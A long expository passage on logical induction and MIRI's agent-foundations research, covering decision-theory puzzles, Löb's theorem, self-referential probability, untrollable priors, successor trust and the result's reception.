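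Such an agent learns to leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. It also learns to cross the bridge if the troll punishes only inconsistency and arithmetic is consistent, because crossing then always yields the 10 that the hypothesis "cross and expect 10" predicts. The agent can consider a proof that the bridge will explode, but only as the basis of one hypothesis among many. A troll that blew up the bridge in every test round could still stop the agent from learning to cross.

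The theory does not overcome Garrabrant's second obstacle, because it judges each round by that round's reward alone. When Omega asks for $100, refusing always yields the reward predicted by the hypothesis "refuse and lose nothing", so an agent that knows the digit learns to refuse. Like logical induction, the theory applies only in the long run and gives no odds for a single bet on Goldbach's conjecture. Its agents also don't assign probabilities to sentences, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger definition could make the agents' beliefs coherent.

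### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem, which keeps an agent off the troll's bridge, can also help two programs cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a program called FairBot that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once, after reading its opponent's source code. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. To see why, let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so φ is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths about these programs.

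A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Two FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but finding a useful limit is an open problem. A FairBot that finds no proof within its limit treats an opponent that probably cooperates like one that certainly defects. Levine suggests using logical induction to fill this gap. The price of "the opponent cooperates" would give a program a degree of confidence about unfamiliar code while the search for a proof continues.

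This use avoids part of the problem with untaken actions, because the opponent does either cooperate or defect, so bets on it can pay out. But a program also needs a rule for turning its confidence into a choice, and if it picks whichever action scored highest when it explored, it may learn to defect. In 2017, Demski had considered a different rule, under which a program cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the market's probability that its opponent will. If two programs follow this rule and their markets track their behaviour, a 50% chance of cooperation rises to 51%, then 52%, and eventually to nearly full cooperation. This arrangement is unstable, however, because a program facing such an opponent does better by cooperating slightly less often than the rule requires.

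## After 2016: Beliefs about one's own beliefs and successors

An agent may put off a hard decision until it has thought longer, or build another program to make the decision. Either way, it relies on reasoning that has not happened yet, so it needs some idea of how good that reasoning will be. Löb's theorem severely limits how much agents that accept only proofs can trust such reasoning. Logical inductors can trust it more, at least when the later reasoning is their own.

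### Why proof is not enough

Suppose an agent takes an action only if Peano arithmetic proves that the action is safe, and considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that, in a purely logical system, the agent can trust the successor if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. Let φ be the sentence "action b is safe", for some action b that the successor might take. The successor takes b only if Peano arithmetic proves φ (written □φ), so the agent needs a proof of □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves this only if it proves φ. The agent can therefore approve only those of the successor's actions that it could have approved directly, and it must check them one by one.

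Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit them with the "Vingean principle" that a theory of trust must allow for successors whose actions the builder cannot predict. Fallenstein and Soares discussed the same problem in 2015 as "Vingean reflection". Stronger axioms only delay the obstacle. An agent that adds the axiom □φ → φ to Peano arithmetic for every φ can approve a successor that uses plain Peano arithmetic. But that successor cannot approve another one like itself, so each generation has to be weaker than the last.

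### Knowing one's own probabilities

A reasoner who uses probabilities can contradict herself when she reasons about her own beliefs, even though she does not need a proof that she is always right. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* discusses a sentence equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is less than 1/2". If a reasoner obeys the laws of probability and always knows her own probabilities exactly, any probability she gives this sentence leads to a contradiction. If she gives it less than 1/2, she is certain that she does, so she must also give it probability 1. If she gives it 1/2 or more, she is certain that it is false, so she must also give it probability 0.

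Even a modest form of self-knowledge can lead to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that anyone who is certain of something is also certain that she is certain of it. Take a sentence equivalent to "this sentence does not have probability 1". If it had probability 1, the principle would make the reasoner certain that it does, and so certain that the sentence is false. She cannot be certain of both a sentence and its denial, so the sentence does not have probability 1. But she has now proved the sentence, so if she gives every theorem probability 1, she must also give it probability 1.

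The first partial escape came in 2013 from Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. A sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a predicate for its own truth, but it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities of its own sentences. These probabilities can satisfy the following rule for all fractions a and b:

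if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The reasoner knows her own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. This makes the troublesome sentence harmless. If its probability were below 1/2, the rule would make her certain of the sentence, and if it were above 1/2, certain of its denial. Either would be a contradiction, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. The rule then makes her certain that it lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around 1/2, but she remains undecided about whether it is below 1/2. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop where the others helped work it out. The result shows that such probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to compute them.

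### Trusting arithmetic for any given length of time

Logical inductors are computable, and they can come to trust the theory they reason about in a way that a proof-based agent cannot. An inductor for Peano arithmetic always keeps some doubt about the theory's consistency, as long as the theory is in fact consistent. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable function f, however fast it grows,

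P_n("no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols") → 1

A program can check all proofs up to a given length, so each of these sentences is a theorem and provability induction applies. The inductor learns to expect that no particular search will find a contradiction, even one that would take far longer than the age of the universe. It can learn the same about a stronger theory, such as set theory, if that theory is consistent.

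A program that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction could do the same, but it might take a very long time to find the contradiction in an inconsistent theory. Suppose a fast program writes down one inconsistent theory each day. An inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is consistent" approaches $0 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are much too long for anyone to have found.

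Its beliefs about programs that run forever are similar. If a program never stops but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, the price of "the program stops at some point" stays above $0 in the limit. But for every computable f, the day-n price of "the program stops within f(n) steps" approaches $0. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that none of this involves self-reference, since trusting Peano arithmetic is different from trusting oneself.

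### A sentence about its own price

For every day n, Gödel's technique provides a sentence χ_n that is equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below 80 cents". Suppose the price on day n is 70 cents. Then χ_n is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 30 cents once the deductive process has worked out what the price was. If the price is 90 cents, χ_n is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 90 cents. If prices kept straying from 80 cents by some fixed amount, one of these traders could repeat the bet without ever risking much at once, and would exploit the market. In a logical inductor, therefore,

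P_n(χ_n) → 0.8

The sentence is false when its price is exactly 80 cents and true when the price is just below, but no trader can exploit this because strategies have to be continuous. The prices end up so close to 80 cents that traders cannot predict which side they will fall on. The calibration guarantee also implies that the share of true sentences so far repeatedly returns to about 80%.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks her how likely it is that she will give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If she becomes confident that she will, she has a reason to give the claim a high probability, which would make it false. If she becomes confident that she won't, she has a reason to give it a low probability, which would make it true. Her probability swings until it is so close to 80%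 that she cannot guess which side the scanner will show.

The introspection theorem covers ordinary sentences as well. Let φ_n be a sequence of sentences that a fast program can write down, let a_n and b_n be bounds that a fast program can compute from the prices, and let δ_n be a margin that shrinks to 0. Then there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

1. If P_n(φ_n) is above a_n + δ_n and below b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n.
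2. If P_n(φ_n) is below a_n − δ_n or above b_n + δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n.

For example, if the price of φ_n is 80 cents every day, the inductor becomes nearly certain that the price is between 70 and 90 cents. The theorem guarantees nothing about prices within δ_n of a bound, which is where the prices of the paradoxical sentences end up. The 2013 rule left a similar gap. Here the gap has a positive width every day, but the prices are computable. Like the other guarantees, this one does not cover any particular price on any particular day.

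### Given that I will later be 95% sure

To describe what an inductor expects of its later prices, Garrabrant and colleagues need expected values, but the market trades only in sentences. They therefore define the expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1 as an average of prices:

E_n(X) = (1/n) · [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + ... + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")]

If the market's prices on day 10 put all the probability on X being 0.35, the first four sentences cost $1 each and the other six cost nothing, so E_10(X) is 0.4. The approximation gets finer every day.

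The first result about later beliefs is that, if f(n) is a later day such as 2n, the difference between P_n(φ_n) and E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)") approaches 0 as n grows. When n is large, today's price is therefore about equal to today's expectation of the later price. If the inductor assigns equal probability to later prices of 60 and 90 cents, φ_n already costs about 75 cents.

This rules out a predictable change of mind, but it does not say that the later price will be a good guide to the truth. For that there is the self-trust theorem. For large n, up to an error that shrinks to 0,

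E_n("1(φ_n) · Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p)") ≥ p · E_n("Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p)")

Here 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise, and Ind is roughly 1 if the later price is above p and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the expected value on the right gives an easier version to read:

P_now(φ given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately

The inductor's probability for φ, given that it will later assign φ a probability above 95%, is at least about 95%, even if its current probability for φ is low. Suppose φ costs 30 cents now, and the inductor gives a 20% chance that the price will later exceed 95 cents. It must then price the combination "φ is true and will later cost more than 95 cents" at about 19 cents or more, since 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.

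Ind is a soft threshold. With p at 95 cents and a margin of one cent, it is 0 for any later price up to 95 cents, rises linearly to 1 at 96 cents, and stays at 1 above that. The margin shrinks over time. With a sharp threshold the theorem would be false, because of sentences such as "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Given that the later price will be 50 cents or more, this sentence is certainly false, so the inductor should give it a probability of 0, but the theorem would require at least 50%. With a soft threshold, the theorem barely constrains the inductor in this case, because the later price will be so close to 50 cents that Ind is nearly 0 and both sides of the inequality are close to 0.

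### Proofs shown in a misleading order

Each day, a logical inductor sets new prices that balance its traders' orders. The usual method in probability theory is instead to keep a single set of probabilities and condition it on each new fact. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Demski showed that conditioning can go wrong in mathematics, even if the reasoner sees only correct proofs. The simplest version of the argument is mainly due to Garrabrant.

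Suppose a reasoner's probabilities are computable, respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and give no theorem a probability of 0. A "troll", someone who wants to manipulate her, picks a sentence φ that she is unsure about.

1. There is a theorem ψ with P(ψ given φ) ≤ 1/2. If there were not, a program could tell theorems from refutable sentences by checking whether their probability given φ is above 1/2. The argument from Rosser's sentence shows that no program can do this.
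2. The troll searches for such a ψ and shows her a proof of "if φ then ψ". This is a theorem because ψ is.
3. She conditions on it and drops the possibility that φ is true and ψ is false. Her new odds on φ are P(φ and ψ) / P(not φ), which is at most half of her old odds, P(φ) / P(not φ).

If she starts with a probability of 50% for φ, one such proof can lower it to 33%, the next to 20% and the next to 11%. After ten proofs it is about 0.1%. The troll can then raise it again by proving consequences of "not φ", and he can keep alternating forever if the theory does not settle φ. He can also mislead her badly about a sentence that somebody will eventually prove.

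No single step of the reasoner's response is foolish. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may well become less confident in the axiom. The troll keeps finding surprising consequences of one side and never mentions those of the other.

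Demski had hoped to avoid such problems by conditioning on a sentence being provable instead of on the sentence itself, but proved that a troll can still win. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, written soon afterwards, Demski called the assumptions behind this approach highly questionable. Demski was less worried about trolls than about reasoners who mislead themselves, since anyone searching for proofs must do so in some order. A colleague at MIRI suggested that the mistake is to ignore how the evidence was selected. For example, a person who sees only blue balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions if she knows that somebody is picking out the blue ones. Demski did not find a good way to model this for proofs.

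Logical inductors don't have this problem, since their prices converge in whatever order the deductive process releases theorems.

### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presented Eisenstat's way to keep both conditioning and convergence in January 2018. His method simplifies Demski's 2012 process, which draws random sentences and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones. Eisenstat draws sentences from a fixed distribution μ that gives each one a positive chance, and rejects a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A program can always detect such contradictions.

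The new idea is to treat the order of the draws as the order in which the reasoner will see proofs. When she sees a proof of φ on day n, she conditions on "the nth sentence drawn is φ", which tells her more than "φ is true". As long as her evidence leaves φ undecided, φ could be the next sentence drawn, and so could its denial. Therefore

μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(not φ)

However many surprising consequences of φ a troll proves, he cannot push its probability below μ(φ).

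Her probabilities also converge, even for a sentence φ that nobody ever proves or refutes. For any large finite set of permanently undecided sentences that includes φ, she eventually sees every logical relation between them that the proofs will ever reveal. She is then almost certain that the process will draw φ or its denial before any undecided sentence outside the set, so a new theorem about other sentences hardly affects her probability for φ. The limit depends only on which sentences she eventually sees, not on their order. If she eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is coherent.

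A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected that the bounds do little for most sentences. The chances in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. For almost every sentence, a troll can still push the probability from under 1% to over 99% and back, though not forever. Another commenter called the method "a bit cheaty". The reasoner assumes that the next proof is a fresh draw from μ, whatever she has seen before. Even if someone shows her one blue ball after another, she never learns to expect blue. The presentation still describes logical induction as the gold standard for logical uncertainty.

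### Does a rational change of mind have to be Bayesian?

Demski drew a more general conclusion in 2020, using ideas that Richard Jeffrey had developed under the name "radical probabilism". On the usual view, a rational person changes her probabilities only by becoming certain of some A and moving every other probability from P(B) to P(B given A). Jeffrey first relaxed the demand for certainty. If her probability for A changes to c without making her certain, she can set

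P_new(B) = c · P(B given A) + (1 − c) · P(B given not A)

For example, a quick test may make a mathematician 95% sure that a large number is prime. If her probability for a conjecture is 70% given that the number is prime and 10% given that it is not, her new probability for the conjecture is 67%.

This rule still assumes that the probabilities given A stay the same. According to Demski, a person who thinks for longer may have to change those too, often in ways she cannot predict. For example, someone who saw a convincing proof of a result that almost everyone thought false might have no plan for what to believe next. The Dutch book argument for conditioning works only if the bookie knows how a person will revise her beliefs, and she cannot tell him this if she cannot foresee it herself.

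Rationality still constrains the whole series of changes. A person's probability today should equal her expectation of her later probability. Suppose she gives X a probability of 70% but expects to give it 60% next week. A bookie sells her a ticket that pays $1 if X is true for 70 cents, and pays her 60 cents for a promise to give him the ticket's price next week. Next week he uses that payment to buy the ticket back, and he keeps 10 cents whatever the price is. Demski also asks for convergence and calibration, which logical inductors have and conditioning does not guarantee.

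In Demski's example, someone is sure that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds on two thirds and each tail halves them. After a surplus of five heads, she is 97% sure of two thirds. Such surpluses will almost surely keep appearing and evening out forever, bringing her back to 50% each time. A reasoner who noticed this pattern would take each new surplus less seriously, but one who only conditions on the tosses cannot, because neither of her hypotheses allows for the pattern.

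A Bayesian can reasonably reply that the person should have included a fair coin among her hypotheses, and that the example shows only that she started with bad hypotheses. Laplace's rule, for instance, converges for a coin with any bias. Demski answers that a reasoner inside a world larger than itself cannot include the true hypothesis about that world. However, Eisenstat's prior shows that conditioning can converge in mathematics too, if the reasoner conditions on enough. Another objection is that radical probabilism permits almost any single change of belief and does not explain where good changes come from. Logical induction supplies a method, but many other methods would also satisfy Jeffrey's conditions.

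Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that a person who learns A can reasonably change her probabilities given A if she also revises her view of what makes A true. Suppose she hears a knock and becomes certain that Alice or Bob is at the door, but the voice sounds more like Alice's. Her probability that it is Alice, given that it is one of them, goes up. A Bayesian would reply that she has also learned something about the voice and should condition on that too.

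Eisenstat made a similar move for logical inductors in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. On any day, an inductor has set real prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence that lists all of tomorrow's prices is too long to be among them, so one can choose its price freely without breaking the logical induction criterion. Eisenstat chooses these prices so that, for every possible list Q,

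P_n(φ given that tomorrow's prices are Q) = the price of φ in Q

and so that today's price of φ is the average of its prices in the possible lists, weighted by their probabilities. The step from today's prices to tomorrow's then counts as conditioning on the new list.

This gives the Bayesian a description of the change but no way to calculate it, because the inductor has to find tomorrow's prices before it can condition on them. Demski and colleagues also note that an inductor could satisfy the conditions by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then have given every actual change a probability of 0. The conditions therefore need at least one more requirement, which nobody has settled on yet.

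### From later beliefs to successors

The self-trust theorem is about the later prices of the same algorithm. It does not cover a computer that is supposed to run the algorithm but has a hardware fault. It also gives one logical inductor no general reason to trust another, even if the other has run for much longer. For example, two inductors' prices for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" may approach 70 cents and 30 cents. Both inductors can meet the criterion, and no theorem will ever show that either was wrong. The self-trust theorem also does not cover what a successor will do, since a successor may have excellent beliefs and use them to pursue some other goal.

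Demski and colleagues study trust in actions more directly. They say an agent trusts another agent, or its later self, if it would not choose to modify that agent when given the chance. A property "tiles" if agents that have it do not want to change it in their later selves. They hope such results will eventually help show that an AI system will keep its safeguards, that people can justifiably trust it, and that it will let people correct it.

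Their agents use updateless decision theory. The simplest version picks a complete policy at the start. If the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour and so is just as good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has already made every decision and has no later reasoning to trust.

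A second version chooses one action at a time, but can then fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice and forgets the first choice in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two thirds sure that its other choice is red, it presses red, although green twice would be better. This agent would have a reason to modify itself, so a theorem about it must assume that such failures do not occur. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

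1. Suppose an action would force the agent to do b in some other situation. Since only behaviour matters, the action is worth the same as an outwardly identical action without the modification, together with doing b anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions in the two situations.
3. The agent expects its own choice in the other situation to be as good as the one in the best pair.
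4. It can therefore do at least as well now with some action that modifies nothing.

This respects the Vingean principle, since the agent only has to know the rule by which it will choose later, not the choice itself. But Demski and colleagues admit that their assumptions are strong. They assume that a modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The third step also requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding the move. The follow-up notes *Tiling Without Omniscience* relax this last assumption. If the agent's estimate is off by at most ε, no modification looks better by more than ε. To rule out a lasting preference for modification, the error would still have to shrink to 0 for all available modifications together as the agent learns.

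An agent that reasons about its own expectations in this way also needs probabilities that can refer to themselves. The 2013 framework allows this but is not computable. Logical induction is computable and has the theorems on introspection and self-trust, so Demski and colleagues take it as their starting point. But an inductor's early prices are too poor for an updateless agent to act on. Demski and Martín Soto added conditions that make a version of updateless decision theory possible for inductors. *Understanding Trust* describes this version as not very good and reports that it did not lead to a theorem about trust.

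Demski and colleagues would like an agent that uses later information unless it has a good reason to ignore it. In one example, Omega tosses a biased coin and, if it lands tails, gives $100 to agents it predicts would have paid $10 on heads. The agent first watches some practice tosses. If Omega's prediction takes those tosses into account, the agent should too, and should pay as long as the chance of heads seems to be below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. An inductor's later thoughts ought to work like the practice tosses, but it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent only thinks. Eisenstat's lists of prices are one candidate. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this idea, with a few further conditions on beliefs about very long sentences, would be enough for a theorem,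 but they have not proved one.

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research programme, wondered whether such work needs to overcome the obstacle from Löb's theorem. One could instead assume that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the agent becomes very capable underneath it. This might make it easier to argue that the agent will have some desirable properties, but the argument would not apply to an agent that rewrites itself completely.

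## Why this question could be answered, and how far it was

The ideas behind logical induction are much older than the result. Ramsey and de Finetti worked out the Dutch book argument in the 1920s and 1930s, Solomonoff described his ideal predictor in 1964, and computer scientists adopted polynomial time as their standard for a fast program in the mid-1960s. Nobody combined these ideas to assign a probability to a digit of pi until 2016. The same small group of researchers also worked on what an agent would have received from an action it did not take, and that question still has no accepted answer. A good explanation of why they succeeded on the first question should also account for why they have not succeeded on the second.

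### Proofs eventually settle the bets

A claim about a digit of pi can be checked independently of what anyone believes, because someone can calculate the digit and settle every bet on it.

Beliefs about untaken actions have no such standard, which is why the false belief that the $10 is worthless can last forever in Garrabrant's market. Exploration supplies one and removes the error, which supports this explanation.

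Exploration can also measure the wrong payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it shows the agent what an unforeseen defection earns, but not what the agent would earn by defecting as a policy. This problem doesn't arise with a digit of pi, which is the same whoever computes it and for whatever reason.

An outside standard cannot fully explain why this question could be answered, because proofs could already settle bets on pi in 1950, when the question was still open. It also doesn't help with updatelessness. An agent in the bet with Omega has to decide whether to act on its present beliefs or its earlier ones, and calculating a digit of pi doesn't settle that.

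### Demands precise enough to conflict

Researchers also had a list of properties they wanted, and some of these have seen little progress. Two examples are giving sensible answers about mathematical falsehoods and using old evidence, as when Einstein's theory gained support from Mercury's orbit. Garrabrant and colleagues think logical inductors use old evidence only in a weak sense, by getting better at finding patterns in data they already have. A full account would explain how to come up with a new theory, which was most of Einstein's work. An inductor instead finds its "theories" by going through every fast method of detecting patterns.

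It helped more that two of the demands became precise enough to conflict. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned reviews of earlier MIRI papers, and Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, replied to them in September 2016. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* was not very impressed, and one reviewer of the paper on late feedback thought it added very little to existing knowledge. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own. Before seeing the reviews, he had put the chance of a good verdict from outside reviewers at 20% for the first paper and 8% for the second. He was interested in the two together because the clash between their methods led to logical induction.

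Impossibility theorems narrowed the search further. The 2013 result of Demski and Sawin made Gaifman's condition the obvious one to drop, and dropping it lost little. Such theorems are less useful when every condition is hard to give up. An example comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of such outcomes satisfies a short list of conditions that each seem hard to deny. Philosophers still disagree about which condition to reject.

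### Bookies in place of predictors

Garrabrant and colleagues attribute their success to combining Solomonoff's approach with Gaifman's, using traders who each know very little, and requiring trading strategies to be continuous, though they call this explanation speculative.

Soares points out a problem with extending Solomonoff's predictor to cover every sentence of a formal language, as Gaifman's probabilities do, by feeding it a list of which sentences are true. The predictor would give a probability of 0 to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic being true together, so it could not condition on them. There are infinitely many of these axioms because the principle of induction supplies a separate one for each property the language can express. Demski's 2012 method has the same problem when it does not start from the axioms.

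Logical induction replaces the predictors in the mixture with traders, which don't have to predict anything. A trader's money measures how well it has done and limits its influence, since a trader that has lost its budget can no longer move prices.

There were other ways to combine logic and probability, such as Markov logic networks, which represent logical formulas as a graph of connected variables. Garrabrant and colleagues note that to reason about a program, such a graph would need a node for every intermediate state of the program on every input. Computing the probabilities would then be hardly easier than running the program.

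However, good theories do not always combine well. Logical induction and the rule of maximising expected payoff are both successful, but together they can produce an agent that takes the $5 every day.

Continuity may explain part of the difference. Garrabrant and colleagues believe it lets inductors handle sentences about their own prices, and suspect it would help other limited reasoners avoid paradoxes of self-reference. A price can settle at 80 cents when higher and lower prices would both be wrong, but an agent choosing between two bills has no middle option, and a tiny change in expected payoffs can switch its choice. Randomising would restore continuity, though Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer rejected that remedy.

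### Asking about sequences instead of single numbers

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent decades looking for logical rules that would determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In 1952 he described a whole family of such rules. Applied to the digits of pi, they give the probability that the next digit is a 7 as

(number of sevens so far + λ/10) / (number of digits so far + λ)

The number λ determines how slowly the reasoner moves away from treating all ten digits equally. Laplace's rule is the case λ = 10. The first ten decimals of pi contain no 7, and the first 1,000 contain 95:

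| λ | Probability of a 7 after 10 decimals | After 1,000 decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 9.5% |

Nobody has found a generally accepted argument for one value of λ. There is therefore no agreed way to determine the right probability after seeing ten decimals, but the choice of λ makes almost no difference after a thousand.

*Logical Induction* requires a reasoner to produce a sequence of prices that no fast trader can exploit. Reasoners who start with very different prices can all meet this criterion, and they still come to agree on pseudorandom digits.

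A similar change of question produced the best progress on decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer removed the five-and-ten problem by asking which sequences of choices hold up against hypotheses that the agent must sometimes test. But they avoided the question about untaken actions, which shows that changing the question can also leave out the hard part.

Soares suggests that another reason for the success was that few people were looking. He describes MIRI's best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning problems that are not especially hard but do not suit the usual methods of computer science. This may explain why the ingredients went unused for half a century. It doesn't explain why the problem of counterfactuals wasn't solved too, since the same people took the same unusual approach to it.

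One success is too little evidence to choose confidently among these explanations. The outside standard and the change of question fit the failures best. Counterfactuals have no outside standard, and the work on decisions advanced where researchers found a question about sequences that outcomes could settle.

### Carnap's test for an exact replacement

A precise criterion may still be a poor replacement for the everyday idea of a reasonable guess. Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) sets out how to judge such replacements, which he called explications. His example is the word "fish", which people once used for almost any animal that lives in water. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because they could make more generalizations about the narrower group. Carnap required an explication to be similar to the old idea, exact, fruitful and simple,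 with simplicity the least important.

Logical induction is similar to the everyday idea of reasonable guessing when applied to long sequences, such as the digits of pi and of 1/7. But most people would call someone unreasonable today for giving 90% to a 7 at one particular place in pi. The criterion never rules out a single price, because a logical inductor remains one after finitely many of its prices are changed. Carnap allowed an explication to depart a long way from ordinary usage, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. Still, logical induction departs further, because whales were an odd case of fish and a guess about a single claim is a typical case of a reasonable guess.

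Fixing the deductive process and the time limit for traders makes the criterion exact. Garrabrant and colleagues describe several variants, besides other time limits, that would work in much the same way. In one, traders do not see the prices but can draw random truth values for a sentence according to its current probability. Each variant is as exact as the original, so exactness gives no reason to prefer one version over another.

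The criterion's greatest strength is its fruitfulness, at least in theory. Many properties follow from it, and MIRI also lists one that makes inductors easy to adapt. Conditioning a logical inductor on further sentences gives another logical inductor, so an inductor that has no mathematical axioms built in can be turned into one for arithmetic by conditioning it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

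The practical benefits are still mostly hoped for. MIRI gives the example of a computer that tries to learn what a person wants by watching her play chess. If she makes a losing move, the computer should not conclude that she wanted to lose. Modeling her as a reasoner who cannot see every consequence would allow for the possibility that she made a mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an experiment in which simple traders would bet on a narrow range of claims while a standard approximation method searched for suitable prices. They left open whether this would work well, and the existing Python implementation is far too small to show whether it would.

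The criterion is simple enough to state in one sentence, although that sentence relies on definitions of markets, traders, plausible worlds and net worth. In an email that Soares reprints, Yudkowsky predicted that useful techniques for AI safety would have a core that fits in three paragraphs, and that reviewers would think they could have come up with it themselves. The criterion fits that description better than the algorithm and its proofs do.

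### Answered, or quietly dropped?

There is a good case that logical induction answers the question, with proofs that anyone can check. It provides a standard that a reasoner with finite time each day can meet. When someone estimates the probability that a digit is 7, for one distant digit after another, the standard distinguishes estimates of 10% from estimates of 90%, provided the digits are pseudorandom.

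One can also argue that the theory dissolves part of the question, since it allows a probability of either 10% or 90% for a single digit today. On this reading, only the method for setting prices can be good or bad, and no further fact makes one of today's numbers right. Still asking which number is correct is like distinguishing vibrations from experiences and then asking whether the falling tree really made a sound.

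However, this does not meet Yudkowsky's standard for a dissolution. Logical induction explains how a market could set prices, but not why people expect a single correct price. Someone selling a $100 ticket today still wants to know what to charge, and she will probably still think a buyer who pays $90 is being foolish.

The theory answers the question for infinite sequences of claims, but not for a single claim. Even in the long run, the answer is not always unique, because two logical inductors can converge to different probabilities for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

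### What the result was worth

From the start, Garrabrant and colleagues called logical induction a "partial solution" and said that it captures a portion of good reasoning. They also noted that researchers do not agree on what form an algorithm for good reasoning under logical uncertainty should take.

MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), written by several staff members and posted under Soares's name, calls the kind of progress the institute wanted "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, at ten Soares was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and about what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he no longer was, although he was no better a mathematician than the best of 1700, who had shared the confusion, because Georg Cantor and others had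 since worked out coherent concepts that anyone could learn.

Deconfusion can both answer questions and dissolve them. Cantor's theory gives exact answers about the sizes of infinite sets, and it also shows that "infinity minus infinity" has no single value. Logical induction is a similar mixture. MIRI counts it among its achievements, but describes it as a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics and "not a full answer" to how such reasoning works. Eight months earlier, *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) still gave logical uncertainty as a central example of the problems MIRI was working on.

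Opinions of its practical value were more divided. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after a grant of $500,000 the year before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) gives as a main reason a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher generally regarded in the field as outstanding. But the views of its technical advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, on balance, of the value of MIRI's research. The review is good evidence that a strong outsider admired the work, but weaker evidence that the work would be useful, since it is one anonymous person's opinion.

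Logical induction was part of MIRI's effort to develop a complete and principled account of reasoning and decision-making. That year Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, personally thought there was about a 10% chance that such an account, once mature, would significantly help people build AI systems that do what they should. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair an AI system. But he allowed that theories of logical uncertainty might inspire practical researchers, two of whom had told him they were inspired by an idealised agent based on Solomonoff's work.

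Soares replied that the better comparison was with the theories of Thomas Bayes, Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. Bayesian probability helps people judge practical methods even when no program follows it exactly, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to help in the same way. *My take on agent foundations* also describes the aim as making important concepts clearer, not building an AI with a "logical induction module".

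Solomonoff's theory would be the closest precedent, but its influence is hard to judge. MIRI says it led to several practical methods that combine many predictors, but Soares conceded to Dewey that the idealised agent based on it had limited influence, partly because researchers were already using its main ideas. Dewey's doubts are about usefulness for AI, and the question about pi could have a good answer even if engineers never need it.

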